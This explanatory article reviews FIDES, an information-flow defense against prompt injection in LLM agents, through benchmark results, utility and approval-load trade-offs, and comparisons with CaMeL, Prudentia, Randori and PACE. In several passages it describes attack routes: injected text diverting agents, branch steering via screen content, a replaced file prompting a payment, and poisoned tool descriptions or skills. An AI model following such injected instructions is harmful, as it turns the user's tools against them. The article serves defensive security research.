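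A program in the LLMbda calculus can request isolation by starting a separate conversation or clearing the current one. A computer-checked proof shows that every program in the language satisfies a form of non-interference that allows leaks through whether the program finishes. A program must use an explicit "endorse" instruction to treat untrusted data as trusted, and an auditor can find these instructions. Garby and colleagues prove that endorse instructions cannot weaken the protection of secrets. The instructions can weaken the protection against injection, though, and the language lets a careless planner endorse any data.

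## What the guarantees cost, and how FIDES was received

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo in 2025, mainly with OpenAI's GPT-4o. They wrote the injections assuming the attacker knew the agent's tools. Against an undefended agent, 152 injections succeeded. None succeeded against FIDES with its policies on, and 21 did with them off.

Policy checks, rather than the FIDES planner, brought the number of successful attacks down to zero. A basic planner that reads every email in full also let no attacks through once its tool calls had to pass these checks. The simpler variable-passing planner, which cannot read its variables, stopped every attack without any policies. Without policies, FIDES did about as well as Tool Filter, a probabilistic defense in which the model discards tools that seem unnecessary before starting work. Tool Filter let 20 injections through. All three planners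 can stop the attacks, so the reason to choose FIDES is that it completes more tasks on average.

AgentDojo recorded three successful attacks against FIDES with policies, which Costa and colleagues corrected to zero by hand. The benchmark sometimes counts an attack as successful when the agent requests a tool call, even if the program then blocks the call. Costa and colleagues also excluded attacks whose results their policies allow, such as adding a calendar event with no participants, and attacks that only change the agent's wording, such as making it praise a tourist spot. These exclusions are reasonable, but "zero" means that no attack broke the policies, and some attackers could still have got something they wanted.

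The labels also made the test easier. Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if at least one attack in the benchmark used it, so FIDES could not overlook a field that an attacker would use. A developer labeling a real mailbox doesn't know in advance which fields attackers will use. The result is therefore good evidence that FIDES enforces its rules, but only weak evidence of how well anyone would label real data.

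### The tasks FIDES loses

The policies stop a lot of legitimate work. The averages here give each suite equal weight.

| Agent, using GPT-4o | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% | 84.3% |
| Basic planner with policies | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% | 41.9% |
| FIDES with policies | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% | 50.0% |

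The FIDES paper reports that FIDES completes "8 % more tasks" on average than a basic planner. This is the gap of eight percentage points between the last two rows, where both planners are under policy enforcement. FIDES's average is about 34 points below an undefended agent's. The gap is smaller during an attack because injections distract the undefended agent from its tasks, which lowers its average to 72%, while FIDES stays at 50%.

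Travel is the only suite where FIDES does worse than the basic planner when policies are enforced. Many travel tasks use tools that the policies allow even after the planner has read untrusted text, so hiding that text in variables doesn't help with those tasks. GPT-4o also often confused the variables' names or made unnecessary calls that tainted its context.

Better models make fewer of these mistakes. With OpenAI's o1 reasoning model, FIDES with policies averaged 61%, and its lead over the basic planner under policies grew to 16 points. Its travel score rose from 41% to 68%.

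But a better model cannot do much about tasks that the policies are meant to block. Costa and colleagues classified about 44% of the banking tasks and 43% of the Slack tasks as data-dependent, compared with 5% in the office suite and 10% in travel. In several of the banking tasks, the agent has to read a file and follow its instructions, such as to schedule a payment. Reading the file taints the planner's context, so FIDES then blocks the payment. With o1, FIDES completed 56.2% of the banking tasks, almost exactly the share that are not data-dependent. In Slack, it completed 54.3%, while 57.1% of the tasks are not data-dependent. These shares look like rough upper limits, and a stronger planner probably won't do much better unless somebody relaxes the policies or approves the blocked calls.

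The ceiling isn't strict, because an agent can complete a data-dependent task by luck. In one banking task, the agent must change the user's password if there is a suspicious transaction. The planner had access to the amounts and dates but not the descriptions, which were untrusted. It classified a large payment as suspicious and changed the password without checking the description. The password change broke no policy, and AgentDojo counted the task as a success.

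The planner in these tests had no enforced yes-or-no answers, so the scores don't show how many more tasks FIDES could complete with them, or whether an attacker could exploit them.

### Counting approvals instead

Kolluri and colleagues replied in February 2026 that comparisons of this kind are unfair to system-level defenses. Six of the paper's eight authors had worked on FIDES. In practice, they argue, an agent without such a defense is still restricted. GitHub Copilot Chat in the Visual Studio Code editor, for example, can read data without asking but needs the user's approval for other tool calls. The usual comparison doesn't let the FIDES agent ask for help, yet it treats the undefended agent as if its user had approved every call.

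They propose two measures. Let v be the number of tool calls in a run that need a person's approval. An ordinary agent needs approval for every consequential call, while an agent with labels needs it only for calls that fail a policy check.

- The approval load (their "HITL load", for "human in the loop") is the sum of v over all the tasks that the agent completes.
- TCR@k, where TCR stands for task completion rate, is the share of all tasks that the agent completes with v ≤ k. TCR@0 is thus the share it completes without asking anyone, and TCR@∞ is the usual utility score with unlimited approvals.

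Kolluri and colleagues ran AgentDojo with several models. These are the results for OpenAI's o3-mini and GPT-5, including those for Prudentia.

| Agent | Approvals, o3-mini | Completed with none, o3-mini | Approvals, GPT-5 | Completed with none, GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic, no labels | 48.2 | 24.3% | 52.0 | 35.1% |
| Basic, with labels | 32.4 | 35.5% | 40.4 | 43.4% |
| FIDES | 18.8 | 50.1% | 41.3 | 57.1% |
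| Prudentia | 16.4 | 59.1% | 7.3 | 72.7% |

With o3-mini, FIDES needed less than half as many approvals as the agent it was compared with, and it completed twice the share of tasks without any approvals. When approvals were unlimited, both agents completed a little over 60% of tasks.

Prudentia's result with GPT-5 is the most impressive. It completed 72.7% of the tasks without any user intervention, while the basic agent completed 72.3% with no limit on approvals. Prudentia's planner can ask a user to endorse a piece of data. It also receives the policy for each tool and tracks its own label. Before it opens a variable, it must give a reason and list the calls it intends to make next. The FIDES planner receives no information about the policies until one of them blocks a call.

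The advantage depends on the model. With GPT-4o, Prudentia completed fewer tasks without approval than FIDES (42.5% against 50.3%). With GPT-5, FIDES needed about as many approvals as the basic agent with labels, perhaps partly because it completed more tasks. The approval load counts only completed tasks, so an agent can have a lower load because it fails the hard ones. FIDES with GPT-4o had a load of 7.8, but it completed only 56% of tasks even with unlimited approvals.

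Kolluri and colleagues counted approvals in runs without attacks and assumed that the user would approve every call. They therefore measured how often an agent interrupts the user, but did not test whether the user would catch a bad request among the remaining interruptions. They also accept that approvals serve other purposes. For example, a person may notice that the agent has misunderstood the task, which a policy check on labels will not detect.

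Their objection to the old comparison is sound where users actually approve each consequential action. It is weaker for products that no longer require this approval, such as Claude Code with its tool-call classifier. For those products, the fair comparison is between FIDES and a probabilistic filter that rarely interrupts users.

FIDES also costs more to run, because its planner makes extra calls to the quarantined model. Kolluri and colleagues estimate that, with GPT-4o, FIDES cost 1.6 to 4.3 times as much per task as a basic planner with the same labels, depending on the suite. FIDES cost 1.5 to 3.3 cents a task, while Prudentia cost 3.9 to 6.3 cents. Neither team had tried to make its system cheap.

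Kolluri and colleagues also tested Prudentia on WASP, a benchmark for web-browsing agents that uses simulated GitLab and Reddit sites. Injections diverted the undefended agent in 15% to 61% of cases, depending on the site and the model. They never diverted Prudentia, and it needed no approvals. However, this is close to a best case for Prudentia, because the users' tasks were just to upvote a post or comment on it, which an agent can do without reading any untrusted text.

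### Tests by other researchers

Foerster and colleagues compared CaMeL and FIDES by adapting the released code of both to 60 tasks from OSWorld, a benchmark of ordinary desktop work. CaMeL completed 41.7% of the tasks on the first attempt and FIDES completed 33.3%. Within five attempts, CaMeL completed 65.0% and FIDES 66.7%. The systems differed by five tasks on the first attempt and by one task within five attempts, so neither was clearly better.

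They differed far more in cost. CaMeL used 1.88 times as many tokens (the fragments of text that models process and providers charge for) as the undefended agent, and FIDES used 29.6 times as many. CaMeL calls its planner once, whereas FIDES calls it again at every step and resends the whole history. Desktop tasks have many small steps, so this repetition is much more expensive than on AgentDojo.

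The comparison disadvantages FIDES in a way that is easy to miss. Foerster and colleagues removed the policies from both systems and hid all screen contents from both planners. FIDES plans repeatedly so that its planner can respond to new information, but in this test the planner received very little, so FIDES had the full overhead of repeated planning with little of the benefit. Some members of the team, including Ilia Shumailov and Florian Tramèr, had also worked on CaMeL.

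A success rate over five attempts reflects practical use only if someone can tell which attempt worked, and on a real computer the failed attempts may have done something that cannot be undone. The 60 tasks appear to be ones that an undefended agent had already completed. If so, the scores measure how much of that agent's ability the defense preserves.

Both systems were vulnerable to branch steering, in which an attacker uses what is on the screen to influence which planned steps run. Foerster and colleagues tried to prevent it by checking each reading of the screen against the page's underlying code or with a second model, but they found attacks that got past both checks. Stricter checking caught more attacks but also flagged more harmless pages.

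Policies are meant to limit this kind of damage, and Garby and colleagues measured how much they reduce CaMeL's utility. They ran CaMeL three times on each of AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks, with and without policies. Adding policies reduced its completion rate by nearly half, from 66.7% to 37.5% with GPT-5.2 and from 70.8% to 37.5% with MiMo-v2.5. The sample is small, and each figure has a margin of error of more than 20 points, but the drop was about the same size for both models.

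FIDES scored 52.5% and 56.2% on the same suite, but with looser policies. In these tests, they did not check where the account number for a payment came from, which CaMeL's policies can do. The models also differed, so the scores aren't enough to tell which system gives more utility for the same protection.

Garby and colleagues also tested their own agent, Randori, whose planner may endorse untrusted data in advance when it writes its program. With GPT-5.2, Randori completed 75% of the banking tasks with its checks always on. Two of 1,296 attacks across three models succeeded, both on the same task. The user had asked the agent to read a file and make the payment it described, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. When Garby and colleagues removed the planner's ability to endorse data, the attack failed, but the agent could no longer do the task for an honest user. The label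 could not distinguish the honest file from the malicious one because it records where a file came from, and both came from the same place.

They point out that a near-perfect security score doesn't necessarily show that the policies work. In 97 of the 144 banking pairs of task and attack, the program written for the user never contains the call that the attacker needs. Separating planning from reading defeats those attacks without any labels, so only the other 47 pairs test the policies. The same caution applies to FIDES, because the variable-passing planner stopped every attack with its policies off.

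AgentDojo also suits these defenses because its tools have narrow purposes. A developer can require a trusted context for sending money and let the agent read a balance freely. *INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark for agents that work in a terminal, where every action is a command to the same Bash shell. A policy attached to the shell could not treat reading a file differently from uploading it. Foerster and colleagues note the same difficulty with mouse clicks, whose effect depends on what is under the pointer. To use FIDES in these settings, a developer would first need a reliable way to determine what each command or click does.

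*INFUSE* also tests a simpler protection, adding explicit warnings to the prompt. Across 19 undefended models, attacks succeeded in 19.6% of runs on average. On a harder set of tasks and attacks, the warnings cut the average success rate from 58.2% to 14.3%. That is a large reduction for a few lines of text, but a success rate of one in seven would still be a serious problem for a bank. The warnings improved utility for some models but reduced it by 17 points for Gemma-3-12B.

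### Reception among commentators and researchers

Two prominent security commentators responded warmly to CaMeL in April 2025. Willison called it a promising new direction, although he had spent more than two years criticising proposed fixes for prompt injection, and Bruce Schneier welcomed it on his blog. The most detailed assessments of FIDES come from researchers who have tested it or built rival systems.

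Garby and colleagues call the work on CaMeL and FIDES "an inspiring and genuinely promising direction", but they consider both systems hard to trust fully, for formal reasons. Foerster and colleagues credit both with strong guarantees about which actions can run. Kolluri and colleagues, most of whom helped build FIDES, describe it as state of the art and on a par with CaMeL in scope and guarantees.

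Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PACE*, are more critical of the whole approach. They group FIDES with CaMeL as defenses that control the flow of data, and object that labels cover only the flows a system has been set up to track. They are mainly concerned about attacks through tool descriptions and reusable skills, which agents increasingly download from strangers. Costa and colleagues assume that tool descriptions are trustworthy, so the guarantees of FIDES don't cover attacks of this kind.

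PACE instead checks the concrete effects of each call against permissions derived from the user's request. Li and colleagues report that its task completion rate was at most three percentage points below an undefended agent's on eight benchmarks. But their full guarantee covers a stricter version, which would block calls that the tested version can allow. As with FIDES's looser policies, some of PACE's utility comes from relaxing the strictest rule.

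Researchers also compare their own designs with FIDES, but they often test an altered version of it, as Foerster and colleagues and *MAS-Guard* do. A poor score for an altered version doesn't necessarily mean that FIDES as originally described would do poorly.

### Adoption by Microsoft and GitHub

In May 2026, Microsoft released FIDES as an experimental feature of its Agent Framework, a toolkit for building agents. Copilot CLI and the GitHub MCP server, both products of Microsoft-owned GitHub, also include experimental versions. Copilot CLI is a coding agent that works in the terminal. The MCP server gives agents access to GitHub through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools.

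Microsoft's claim that the planner never reads an attacker's text by default describes the product's intended behavior. The published AgentDojo scores don't measure this directly, because they come from a research planner that could open its variables at any time. A product that keeps them closed should be more like the variable-passing planner. That planner was the safest without policies, but with policies it completed about 46% of tasks on average, compared with 50% for FIDES with policies. It did worse than FIDES in the office and Slack suites and slightly better in travel and banking.

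GitHub is a good place to try the idea because it already records whether a repository is public and who may read or change it. That provides much of the labeling that a mailbox would require. Copilot CLI is a harder place to try it because a coding agent in a terminal does much of its work through shell commands.
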